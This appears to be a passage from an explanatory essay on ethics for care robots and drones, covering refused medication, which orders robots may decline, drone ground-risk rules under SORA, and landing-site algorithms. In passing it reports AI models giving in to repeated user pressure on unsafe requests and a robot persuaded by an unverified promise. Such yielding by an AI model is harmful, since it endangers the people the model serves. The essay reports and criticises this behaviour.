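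The study tested written advice rather than robots, and another AI model judged most of the answers, although two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations. More capable models have come out since. Still, a robot in a home would face the same pressure every day from people it is supposed to please. It might refuse at first to make the bath hotter, then agree on the fourth request, though the hotter water would be just as dangerous.

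### Putting checked rules around the model

The best argument for foundation models is that they can deal with situations nobody listed. If a visitor gave the woman someone else's tablets, a foundation model might well notice, since the case resembles that of the child with his grandmother's pill. It could also ask the visitor where the tablets came from. In the nurse robot case, a current model would very probably rank a cardiac arrest above a glass of water, even if its constitution mentioned neither. The video results suggest that noticing the cardiac arrest from across the ward would be harder.

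*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI-controlled machines, concludes that specialised settings need specialised knowledge as well as common sense. A model's general knowledge may include the fact that hot water burns frail skin, but not that a particular resident has lost feeling in her feet. Staff would have to supply that information and update it as her condition changed.

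Many designers therefore combine a model with simpler parts that are easier to check. Ortiz and colleagues let the model suggest a landing site but leave the flying to ordinary control software. *AI Agent Systems* recommends checking plans against constraints before a robot acts, and requiring permission for some actions. A rule enforcer like the one built for the rehabilitation centre could also sit between the model and the robot's motors. The model would interpret what the resident says and propose an action, and the enforcer would block a second dose of medicine even if the resident had persuaded the model to propose it.

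When a system combines rules with a model, engineers can prove things about the rules but not about the model, so the model's judgement still matters most in situations that no rule covers.

If the enforcer learns about the world only from the model, it will act on anything the model invents. A rule against landing near animals would have stopped the drone just as the model did, because the model would have reported two birds that weren't there. Ortiz and colleagues suggest extra confirmations or checks against other sensors. In a care home, a thermometer can measure the bathwater and a dispenser can count the tablets, independently of the model. No comparable instrument can measure whether a woman understands what she is refusing, so the robot must still rely on the model's judgement or fetch a nurse.

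## When a person refuses help or gives a dangerous order

Whether the woman understands what she is refusing bears on the first question that divides the six views, which is whether a robot may act against a person's wishes, for her own good or someone else's. People who argue about this often picture different actions, from reminding her twice to holding her down.

### Persuading, reporting, declining and forcing

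When a patient refuses her tablets, a robot can try to persuade her, for example by explaining what they do or asking again later. She still decides, although persuasion becomes pressure if it goes on too long. The robot can also report her refusal to a nurse. She still doesn't have to take them, but she loses some privacy and may become less honest with the robot.

A robot can decline an order without stopping the person from carrying it out. If a woman tells her robot to flush a week's supply of heart tablets down the toilet and it refuses, she can still do it herself. Refusing is more serious when the person depends on the machine. If a man can't move his own wheelchair and his robot refuses to push it outside, he is more or less confined to his room.

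Finally, the robot can use force by restraining her, blocking a door or hiding the medicine in her food. This takes away her control over her own body or movements, so it needs much stronger justification than a second reminder does.

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally found it unacceptable for a care robot to violate a patient's autonomy. Participants' ratings varied with what the robot did, such as repeating a request or giving medicine by force, and with how serious the patient's condition was.

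### Two arguments about the tablets

The argument for respecting her refusal has three premises:

1. A person who understands a medical choice has the right to decide what happens to her own body.
2. The woman understands what the tablets do and what could happen without them.
3. A robot that made her take them would be making the decision for her.

If all three are true, the robot may not make her take the tablets, even if she would be healthier. The argument for protecting her has four:

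1. Anyone who looks after a dependent person should prevent serious harm to her, unless the remedy is worse than the harm.
2. Missing this dose would seriously harm her.
3. Her "no" comes from confusion, forgetfulness or a false belief, so it doesn't express a real choice.
4. What the robot proposes to do is less bad for her than missing the dose.

Someone can accept the moral principles in both arguments and still be unsure what the robot should do, because the arguments rest on opposite assumptions about whether the woman understands. Her understanding could also vary from one evening to the next, so each argument could be right on some evenings.

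Nurses should respect a patient's refusal, but they should also consider whether an impairment has affected her ability to decide. Nursing ethics generally rejects the stricter paternalist view that she should be protected from a bad choice even if she fully understands it.

Whether a remedy is milder than the harm it prevents depends on the remedy. If a frail woman refuses her tablets, explaining them to her is clearly milder, even for a vitamin pill, and telling a nurse is milder if the dose matters. Force rarely is, since a struggle could break her wrist and she might never trust the robot again. A nurse can tell the robot beforehand how much each dose matters, but the robot would still have to work out whether the woman is capable of deciding to refuse.

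### Why a robot is badly placed to judge capacity

Decision-making capacity is a person's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice. It can differ between decisions and change during the day. Someone who can no longer manage her savings may still be able to explain that a tablet makes her dizzy and that she would rather risk going without it. Disagreeing with a doctor or making an unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks capacity.

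Assessing a person's capacity to decide requires talking to her, and it helps to know her. A robot may have only a few words from her and a view of her face. Deafness, tiredness, an unfamiliar language or irritation with the machine can look like confusion. A person with dementia can also give a fluent, polite answer without understanding the question.

Dyoub and Lisi's example of their fuzzy-logic system assumes a competent adult patient, yet a poor score for mental condition can make the robot press the patient sooner. A patient can be anxious or miserable and still understand exactly what she is refusing.

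Even a fairly accurate robot would make many mistakes when judging whether people have the capacity to refuse help. Suppose that one refusal in ten comes from someone who lacks capacity, and that the robot judges capacity correctly 90% of the time. In 100 refusals, it would correctly flag nine of the ten people who lacked capacity and wrongly flag nine of the 90 who had it, so half of the people it flagged would be competent. These errors would lead to nine unnecessary visits if the robot called a nurse for each flag, but if it used force, it would medicate nine competent adults against their will.

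A robot has an advantage over a visiting doctor because it is with a patient every evening. It may detect that she knew the name of her heart drug yesterday but doesn't today. A nurse who is told about the change can then find out why.

### What people in a nursing home wanted

The elder care study described earlier, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, included 23 people connected with one Swiss nursing home: eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They discussed a robot that would remind residents about therapy and walk with them to the session.

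All the groups accepted a resident's right to refuse a session. However, one therapist said that staff always try at least twice to motivate someone, and doubted that a robot could tell when two more sentences of encouragement were worthwhile. Caregivers and therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about irregular events, and therapists specifically mentioned refusals. These answers suggest that the robot should encourage the resident, accept her answer and tell the staff.

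There was less agreement about residents who wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. One caregiver thought some should not be allowed to, because they can't assess the danger and staff may be unable to find them afterwards. In that situation, the caregiver said, "safety comes first". The researchers instead recommended that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff, who could step in if necessary.

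The caregiver's worry is still reasonable. Missing one therapy session is seldom urgent, but someone who falls in an empty corridor may lie there for a long time. Searching for a missing resident also takes staff away from the others, so her choice affects them too. The study cites earlier focus groups on Sorell and Draper's six values, whose participants similarly agreed that autonomy should come first except where safety was at risk.

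The researchers also recommend that a robot ask residents for consent before sharing health information with caregivers. Like the rules for refused tablets, this recommendation could conflict with telling the nurse, so a home should tell residents beforehand which refusals the robot will always report.

The study shows that people who agree about therapy may disagree about a walk down the corridor. It included only five residents from one home, so it can't show how common these opinions are.

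### Experiments with a nurse who uses force

Laakasuo and colleagues tested the most extreme response to a refusal, which is force. Their participants read a story set in 2035, in which a patient in compulsory treatment refuses medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, that the patient must take it, but the nurse has reason to think it isn't strictly necessary. In one version the nurse forces the patient to take the medicine, and in the other the nurse disobeys the physician and respects the refusal.

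Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The table gives effect sizes as partial η², which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Participants | What else varied | Effect of using force | Extra effect of who used it |
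|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 500 | Whether the physician was a human or an AI | 0.17 | 0.06 |

In all four experiments, participants rated a robot that used force lower than a human who did the same, by 0.56 to 0.97 points in the first three. Robots and humans generally scored about the same when they respected the refusal. People therefore particularly disliked a robot's use of force, rather than objecting to every decision it made.

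Describing the robot as competent didn't remove the gap. Participants preferred that an incompetent human nurse obey the physician, perhaps because they didn't trust that nurse to know better, but they had no such preference for an incompetent robot.

Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 in nine Finnish care homes about the version in which a robot uses force. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mostly about the patient's loss of autonomy. Some residents thought force from a human nurse would be worse, because the nurse would knowingly be violating the patient's wishes. Many said a human could at least explain the order or ask the doctor what it meant. Robots that can converse might partly address this objection, especially if they could connect the patient to the doctor.

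The patient's refusal is easier to accept in this story because the medicine isn't indispensable. But the treatment is compulsory, which makes the refusal harder to accept, since somebody has already decided that it isn't final. The nurse has only two options, and can't persuade the patient or call anyone. The experiments are good evidence that people dislike robots using force, but they are little help in deciding what a robot should do when a confused woman refuses a vital heart drug.

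Later research by Laakasuo's group suggests that the patient's wishes strongly affect how people judge an AI's decisions. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* reports that participants generally found end-of-life decisions less acceptable from an AI than from a human. The difference disappeared when the patient was awake and had asked to die.

*Ethics 4.0* (2023) used a version of the nursing story without physical force. Its 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a home patient with no cognitive problems who refuses an unpleasant medicine. The nurse, again a human or a robot, explains why the medicine matters, then either respects the refusal or tells the patient she will have to take it. Participants judged the nurse who respected the refusal as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy.

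Designing a robot to score well on trust is risky because a more insistent robot might get better ratings from onlookers while treating a competent patient worse.

### Orders a robot should decline

The woman is deciding about her own body when she refuses her tablets, but when she gives an order, she wants the robot to do something. Her right to run her own life doesn't entitle her to every service the robot could provide, so it can decline an order for reasons too weak to justify force. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues say it is critical that robots can reject commands that break moral norms and could harm people.

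Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five tests that an order should pass before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can the robot do it right now?
4. Social role: does the robot's role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate a norm?

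They expressed the last two tests as a logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts an action the person wants as a goal if it has an obligation to do it and no permission to leave it undone. The robot has that permission whenever the action might harm anyone, including the robot itself.

In a demonstration, a small Nao robot stood at the edge of a table and a person ordered it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. It refused a second time, saying the action was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when next ordered to.

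The robot changed its answer when given a new fact, but not when the order was repeated. A care robot should likewise reconsider when a nurse explains that a doctor has changed the dose, but not just because someone asks for the fifth time. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, AI models often gave in to that kind of pressure. The Nao had a different weakness because it trusted the promise, so a liar could have persuaded it to walk off the table.

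The safety rule also covers only harm that the ordered action might cause. Bringing a glass of water harms nobody, so the rule would not stop the nurse robot from fetching one while another patient was in cardiac arrest. To attend to that patient first, the robot would need the priority test, with cardiac arrest already marked as more important.

### Which refusals a user may override

A robot will sometimes be wrong to refuse an order. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that it should always give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to override some refusals. In their scheme, the robot checks in turn whether an order is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it breaks a norm, and whether it is efficient. It runs these checks only when something about the order calls for them, because questioning every order would slow it down.

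| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The robot can't do it | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the robot | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The user must have the authority to override the robot's refusal and must accept liability for the result. If the order breaks a norm, the user must also understand that it does, and the robot and the user should discuss it first.

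One example from Slavkovik and colleagues doesn't fit the table. A blind woman at a pedestrian crossing tells her robot guide dog to go. Her light is green, but the robot refuses because a driver is running the red light. They first place this among the cases in which obeying would cause direct, serious harm and the person should have no power to insist. Later they argue that people should be able to contest a refusal made for their own safety, and in the table they have that power.

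Each position is sensible in some cases, depending on whether the person knows about the danger. The blind woman gave her order because she believed the road was clear, so she hasn't chosen to risk being hit. Someone who knows that a garden path is icy and wants to walk on it anyway has accepted the risk.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The same reasoning justifies a robot in blocking someone's way to a hole she hasn't noticed. This is a rare case in which a robot may use mild force, and the justification ends once she knows about the hole.

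The table could therefore let a person override a refusal made for her safety only if she knows what the robot has detected, can understand it, and would be the one harmed. At the crossing, the robot would stop and tell the woman about the car, which would probably have passed before she could insist. If she ordered it into moving traffic anyway, a driver might swerve and hit someone else, so the refusal would stand because of the danger to others.

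Other parts of the scheme also fail to account for who would be harmed. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate danger to the user with a medical robot that refuses a surgeon's risky approach, but the patient bears that risk, not the surgeon. In another example, an assistant refuses on moral grounds to send phishing emails. Under their table, the user can override this refusal after accepting liability, but that would do little for people who lost their savings. A robot should respond the same way to an order that would seriously harm others, whether it classes the order as dangerous or unethical.

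The classification matters for the glass of water too. If the nurse robot refuses because it has a more important task, the refusal seems to fall under efficiency in the table, and a user may override it in an emergency. A very thirsty patient might consider their thirst an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues clearly don't want that result, and the robot avoids it by recording the reason as danger to another person.

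Orders that mainly endanger the person giving them are harder. Robohub ran a poll about two care robots. In one case, an alcoholic user asks for a drink, and in the other, a user who has had a stroke asks for junk food against his doctor's advice. Among the 325 responses, attitudes differed significantly depending on who owned the robot.

Ownership is a fair basis for deciding which errands a robot runs. If Jack's daughter bought the robot, she can reasonably set it not to order burgers, but owning it doesn't give her the right to have it take a burger out of his hand. In the drinker's case, it is also unclear whether he has the capacity to decide for himself, since an addiction can affect how someone weighs a choice even when he knows all the risks.

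### How the six views decide

| View | The refused tablets | Water beside a cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to people | Accept her answer, tell a nurse and wait | Follow a fixed rule that a suspected cardiac arrest comes first |
| Predict harm | Compare the missed dose with the other harms; her wishes count only if designers score them | Go to the patient in cardiac arrest |
| Ranked rules | Accept, after one explanation if she seems to need it; call the nurse quickly about an urgent dose | Go, because saving a life ranks above comfort |
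| Weighed duties | Accept for a vitamin pill; notify someone about a heart drug | Go, because preventing death is the weightier duty |
| Care and character | Ask why she is refusing and involve someone she trusts | The nearest robot takes responsibility for the patient in danger |
| AI model with written principles | Discuss it with her, then judge whether to accept or call | Very probably go, if the model notices the cardiac arrest |

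All six send the nurse robot to the patient in cardiac arrest. None of them requires the robot to force the woman to take her tablets, although two versions could lead to it. A robot that scored only physical harm, or one that followed Asimov's laws, might decide to hold her down rather than let her miss a heart drug. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the robot should try to persuade her and when it should tell a nurse against her wishes.

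On present evidence, the most defensible default when a patient refuses medication is for the robot to explain, accept the patient's answer and report the refusal if the dose is important. This still protects a confused patient, provided that someone responds to the report. If the robot misjudges the patient's capacity to decide, it also does much less harm than it would by using force. Reporting takes some privacy from a competent patient, which is a good reason not to report a refused vitamin pill.

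Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could have a robot and a clinician separately judge a patient's capacity soon after the same refusal, then compare their answers. They could also compare care homes where robots report every refusal with homes where robots report only urgent ones. That study could measure missed doses, hospital admissions, nurses' response times, and whether residents start hiding their tablets or lying to the robot. If nurses seldom came in time, for example, there would be a stronger case for having the robot do more to persuade residents.

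No trial could show whether a competent woman has the right to make a choice that will shorten her life. While she is well, she could tell the care home what the robot should do if she later becomes confused. That would help the staff, but they would still face a hard decision if she had asked them to make sure she took her heart drug and then, once confused, pushed it away every evening.

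## When helping one person puts others at risk

The second point on which the six views disagree is how much risk a machine may put on people who gain nothing and never agreed. A woman who refuses her tablets takes a risk with her own health, whereas people who live under a drone's flight path bear a risk for somebody else's sake, usually without knowing it. The dispute is partly about whether designers may simply add up the harms and choose the smallest total when a tiny risk to thousands of people helps one patient a great deal.

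A care robot could also endanger others while helping a patient, for example by knocking over a visitor as it hurries to a cardiac arrest. Drones make a better test case because engineers can estimate the danger in advance.

### What a falling drone could do

Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, define third parties as people who neither run a drone flight nor directly benefit from it. The main danger to them is ground risk, the risk that a falling or landing drone injures people below. A simple formula estimates it:

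Expected deaths per flight hour = failure rate × people per square metre × area struck × chance that a strike kills

Suppose a drone fails and falls once in 10,000 flight hours over a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.004 per square metre. A drone a metre wide that drops straight down would hit anyone within an area of about 2 square metres, allowing for the width of a person. Suppose also that half of the people it hits die.

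0.0001 × 0.004 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0000004

That is 4 deaths in 10 million flight hours. All four inputs are illustrative, and the failure rate is usually the least certain. If the real rate is ten times higher, the number of deaths is too. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (la Cour-Harbo, 2018) multiplies the same kinds of probability but has to assume the failure rates, because measuring them would take many flight hours with exactly the same equipment.

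Where a drone hits the ground depends on how it comes down. la Cour-Harbo models four kinds of descent: a ballistic fall, in which an aircraft that has lost most of its lift keeps moving forward as it drops; an unpowered glide; a parachute descent; and a flyaway, in which the autopilot keeps flying the drone but nobody can control it. Wind can carry a parachuting drone a long way, and a flyaway can end anywhere within the aircraft's range. The method uses detailed population maps to calculate the risk at each point along the route, so a planner can find the most dangerous stretch and move it.

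The last two inputs can also overlap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* define the critical area as the area where anyone present would be expected to die. An engineer who starts from that figure has already included the chance of death and should not apply it again.

### What the patient gains

If a person's heart stops in a rhythm that an electric shock can correct and nobody gives chest compressions, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% with each minute before a shock. Swedish researchers have therefore spent a decade testing drones that carry defibrillators.

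In 2017 Claesson and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on 18 test flights to the sites of past cardiac arrests. The drone arrived a median of 5 minutes 21 seconds after dispatch, whereas the ambulances had taken 22 minutes. Drones saved less time in real emergencies. In a 2020 trial in and around Gothenburg, Schierbeck and colleagues sent drones to 12 suspected cardiac arrests. The drones delivered 11 defibrillators and arrived before the ambulance seven times, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds.

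A larger study by the same group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, covered 211 suspected cardiac arrests. Drones took off for 72 of them and delivered 58 defibrillators. In the 55 cases where arrival times could be compared, the drone arrived before the ambulance 37 times, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Only 18 of those 37 patients were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them, two received a shock, and one of those two was alive 30 days later.

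One survivor is weak evidence, since that patient might have lived anyway, but it is enough for a rough comparison. Six-minute flights with the illustrative drone would kill one person on the ground in every 25 million flights. If only one flight in 1,000 saved somebody who would otherwise have died, the service would save 25,000 people for each person it killed. If the drone failed a hundred times as often, the service would still save 250 people for each death.

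The drones in the 2023 study harmed nobody, but 72 flights could not reveal a risk this small. The estimate depends on the formula.

The same drone carrying toothpaste would pose the same risk to the people below without delivering anything that could save a life. The flight might still prevent some deaths by replacing a car journey, but the case for it is far weaker.

### How regulators set a limit

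European regulators mostly use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). An international group of aviation authorities, JARUS (2024), wrote the current version, 2.5, which the EU adopted in September 2025 through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA chose so that drones would be no more dangerous to third parties than aircraft with pilots on board. The illustrative drone meets this target, at 0.4 deaths per million hours.

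Operators usually look up a ground risk class based on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below, rather than calculating deaths themselves. They then subtract points for safety measures. One point generally stands for a tenfold change in risk.

| Step | Example | Ground risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Starting class | Up to 1 m across and 25 m/s, under 5,000 people per km² | 5 |
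| Sheltering | Most people are indoors and the drone can't break through a roof | 4 |
| Softer impact | A parachute with good supporting evidence | 3 |

The operator combines this class with a separate class for the risk of hitting other aircraft to get a level from I to VI, which determines how much proof of safety the authority requires. Where other aircraft are rare, class 3 leads to level II, and the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. Without the two reductions, the drone would stay in class 5 and reach level IV, and EASA would have to verify the design. Anything above class 7 needs full certification, as an airliner does.

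Some of SORA's technical rules are also ethical decisions. The most crowded part of a route sets the risk class for the whole route, so an operator can't offset a minute over a busy square with an hour over fields. The rule also makes the class depend on the population map. According to Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, a more detailed map can artificially inflate the density, so an operator may have to provide more proof of safety than the real danger warrants. EASA says in a footnote that people involved in an operation should accept its risks by informed consent; the risk to everyone else is subject to a numerical limit instead.

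None of SORA's ten steps accounts for a flight's benefits, so a hospital and a burger chain that fly the same drone along the same route get the same risk class. This means regulators don't have to rank cargoes or trade residents' safety for other people's benefit. But it could also ground a drone carrying a defibrillator, even if the flight would save far more people than it endangered.

### What the rules allow over people

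In Europe, drones under 250 grams may fly over people without individual permission, but never over crowds, as Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation*. Flying a heavier drone over a town usually requires an authorisation based on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) keeps SORA 2.0 in force alongside the newer version 2.5, but national authorities can phase it out. Norway stopped accepting new applications based on version 2.0 after 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Like SORA, Britain's own version, set out in the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, aims for the same level of safety as crewed aviation.

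The main American rule for small drones bans flight over people unless they are taking part in the operation, they are under a roof or in a parked vehicle, or the drone fits one of four categories. The lightest category covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) with no exposed blades that could cut skin. Two other categories limit the energy of an impact to 11 and 25 foot-pounds (about 15 and 34 joules). A one-kilogram drone falling at 10 metres a second has 50 joules of kinetic energy, so it would need padding, a parachute or a design that crumples.

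These limits don't suit large delivery drones, which fly under separate approvals. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the final version went to government review in July 2026. The proposal would classify areas into five categories by population density and set stricter requirements for operators over denser areas. Drones could fly over people but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

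### Many flights over the same street

A resident cannot tell from a limit per flight hour how much danger she is in. Jiang and colleagues distinguish collective risk, the number of third parties that a year's flights are expected to kill, from individual risk, the chance that those flights will kill an unprotected person who stays at one spot all year. They found that the European and American rules of 2020 did not account for how risk builds up over many flights. SORA 2.5 still sets its target per flight hour.

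Suppose the illustrative drone makes 100 six-minute flights a day along one route, and that when it fails, it lands somewhere in a strip 3 km long and 100 m wide. About 1,200 people live there. The flights would kill one resident every 685 years on average, so each resident's risk of being killed by them would be about 1.2 in a million a year. Jiang and colleagues report that the Netherlands allows at most one in a million for populated areas around airports and hazardous sites. A route can therefore meet the SORA target on every flight and still exceed a limit that a European country applies to other dangers.

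Spreading the flights over ten routes would cut each resident's risk to a tenth without changing the expected number of deaths. Someone who cares about fairness, and not only about the total, has a reason to prefer this.

Regulators of hazardous sites also disagree about whether one accident that kills ten people is worse than ten accidents that kill one each. Some countries cap the probability of an accident that kills *n* or more people at *C*/*n*^α, where *C* is a constant and α sets how strongly the rule penalises large accidents. Britain uses α = 1, so the cap for ten or more deaths is a tenth of the cap for one or more. The Netherlands uses α = 2, which makes it a hundredth. A falling parcel drone will seldom kill ten people, but the choice of α would matter for a large cargo drone flying over a stadium.

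### How landing software picks a site

Once a drone is coming down, its software has to choose where to land. Luuk van Dijk, who founded a company that develops flight control systems, told the magazine Flying that no system should have to choose "who to kill" every time it lands. He wants aircraft to keep a landing plan ready throughout the flight. This makes such choices rarer, but a drone that loses a motor over a town centre may have no clear place to land within reach.

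Most of the recent software starts by labelling what the camera sees. Loera Ponce and colleagues sort each pixel into a class, such as grass, roof or person, and give each class a risk level. Grass gets 0, paving 1 and a roof 2. This single scale combines property damage, damage to the drone and danger to people. On this scale, a failing drone should prefer an empty pavement to an empty roof, although somebody could walk onto the pavement before it lands.

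de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, use a similar scale from 0 to 4, on which vehicles and pedestrians both score 4. This makes sense for a moving car with a family inside, but an empty parked car also counts as much as a child.

Their drone then picks the point *p* with the lowest value of

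V(*p*) = α × risk + β × distance

The weights α and β determine how far the drone will go to avoid danger. Suppose α is 10, β is 1 and distance is in metres. A crowd directly below scores 40 and an empty lawn 50 metres away scores 50, so the drone lands in the crowd because it has the lower score. Those weights would be a poor choice for a drone that could reach the lawn. But a failing drone may not be able to, so the score has to include distance, and whoever sets the ratio decides how much danger to strangers to accept for a closer landing site.

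The software also stores the highest risk it has detected at each spot, so it still treats a road as dangerous after the cars have passed. The vision-language model described earlier lacked this memory and kept choosing the same highway whenever it looked clear.

de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues ran 100 trials of each configuration in each of four urban scenes, using recorded aerial footage. Their software landed clear of hazards in 90–100% of trials, compared with 45–86% for landing at random. In the first scene it took about 17 seconds with moving traffic, just inside the failing drone's twenty. However, the same kind of image labelling that chose the sites also judged the results, so a person whom it missed both times would not have counted as a failure.

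Some designers accept one kind of error to avoid a worse one. *On the Visual-based Safe Landing of UAVs in Populated Areas* (González-Trejo, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues, 2021) describes a crowd detector that overestimates where people are, because a false alarm only rules out a landing place, while a missed person could die. The design also prioritizes people's safety over the drone's survival.

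### One parameter and three bystanders

*Vision-based Safe Autonomous UAV Docking with Panoramic Sensors* (Nguyen Thuan, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2023) gives a clear example of an ethical decision written as an equation. A camera on a landing pad locates the people nearby. If the drone can no longer hover, it searches within a set radius for the landing spot with the greatest total distance from everyone, while staying at least a minimum distance from each person.

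The designers then weight each person by 1/*d*^α, where *d* is their distance from the hovering drone. If Ana is 2 metres from the drone and Ben is 4 metres away, they count equally when α is 0. Ana counts twice as much as Ben when α is 1 and four times as much when it is 2. Favouring Ana makes sense because she has less time to get out of the way. But choosing α means judging how to share danger between two people, and Nguyen Thuan and colleagues leave it for users to tune.

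More strangely, adding up distances can favour a larger group over a person standing alone. If two people stand together 5 metres to the drone's left and one person stands 5 metres to its right, everybody is equally far from the drone, so α makes no difference. With a search radius of 3 metres, the largest total comes from landing about 7.4 metres from the pair and 3.7 metres from the third person. If the drone moved straight forwards instead, it would land 5.8 metres from all three. The third person ends up closest to the blades only because there are fewer people on that side.

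A designer could avoid this by maximising the distance to the nearest person instead of the sum of all the distances. In this example, the drone would then land 5.8 metres from everyone. The minimum distance in the original software offers some of the same protection, since no gain to other people can override it.

In the master's thesis *Design of Ethical Autonomous Agents for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Fuzzy Logic*, Smith (2022) simulated an aircraft emergency in which each landing option had different ethical implications. Rules based on utilitarianism compared the options using fuzzy logic. Smith connected the rules to the flight simulator X-Plane to check that the aircraft carried out the choice, and added graphs that showed a user the reason for it. The thesis shows that engineers can build a utilitarian landing system and explain its decisions, but it doesn't test whether people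 on the ground would accept them.

### Who gets help first

Aiming for the greatest total benefit can also leave some people waiting. In disaster triage, medical staff usually start with people who will die without quick help but could survive with it. Someone with a broken arm waits, and someone who cannot be saved may wait too. By similar reasoning, a control room with one defibrillator drone and two cardiac arrests to respond to would send the drone to the patient it was most likely to reach in time.

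This is defensible for a single pair of calls, but over the years it would favour people who happen to live near the base. Where drones are based therefore matters more than most choices made during a flight. In 2016, Claesson and colleagues modelled drone responses to past cardiac arrests around Stockholm. In the city, the drone would have arrived before the ambulance 32% of the time and saved 1.5 minutes on average. In rural areas, it would have arrived first 93% of the time and saved an average of 19 minutes.

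Rural flights also endanger fewer people. Over countryside with 50 people per square kilometre, the example drone's ground risk would be 80 times lower than over the suburb. But a rural drone gets fewer calls, so a health service trying to save the most lives with its money might still put its first drones in the suburbs.

The roboticist Martim Brandão found the same kind of problem in search robots. In *Fair Navigation Planning* (2020), Brandão points out that people of different ages, ethnic groups and incomes often live in different parts of a city. A drone that searches wherever it expects to find the most people soonest can reach some groups later than others, even without information about anyone's ethnicity or age. Brandão treats this as a form of indirect discrimination.

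Designers could make the drone find people from each group in proportion to the group's share of the population. This may slow the search, and Brandão warns that some definitions of fairness are counterproductive. For example, a drone could equalise its results for two groups by finding fewer people from the one it served better, which would help nobody. A better rule might guarantee every district a first pass within a set time, then let the drone find as many people as it can. The designers would also need data about who lives where, which some residents may not want a rescue service to hold.

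### Whether people expect robots to sacrifice one for many

Designers would have some reason to build machines that minimise deaths if the public wanted them to. In 2015, Malle and colleagues tested whether it does in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, which reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, a runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to switch the train, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

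The effect seems to depend on what kind of robot people imagine. In a follow-up published in 2016, participants judged a robot differently from a human when the picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz reported in 2021 that Japanese as well as American participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act.

A much larger set of experiments has since weakened the original conclusion. In *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle and colleagues reported 13 studies with 7,670 participants. People had broadly similar views about what humans and robots *should* do. The difference that held up was that participants blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person. Malle and colleagues suggest this is because people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible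 decision, though their evidence is mixed.

These results are a poor reason to program a drone to sacrifice people. A manufacturer might learn from them that customers will blame its machine for doing nothing, but that blame doesn't show that the sacrifice would have been right. The participants also knew exactly who would die, whereas a falling drone can only estimate the probability of hitting each person. And they judged the train dilemma as onlookers rather than as the miner on the side track.

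### May the harms simply be added up?

The case for minimising total harm is that every life counts equally, so a service that saves 25,000 people for each one it kills is better than no service. People also die when drones don't fly, although their deaths are less visible than those caused by a drone hitting someone.

Many people who reject simply adding up risks and benefits across people can still accept the defibrillator drone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it can be fair to expose someone to a risk as part of a system that works to that person's advantage. If a defibrillator drone flew over the 1,200 residents once a day, each would have about a one-in-80-million chance per year of being killed by it. In Sweden, roughly one person in 2,000 has a cardiac arrest outside hospital each year. Nearly everyone under the route therefore gains more safety than they lose, so few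 of them are purely third parties.

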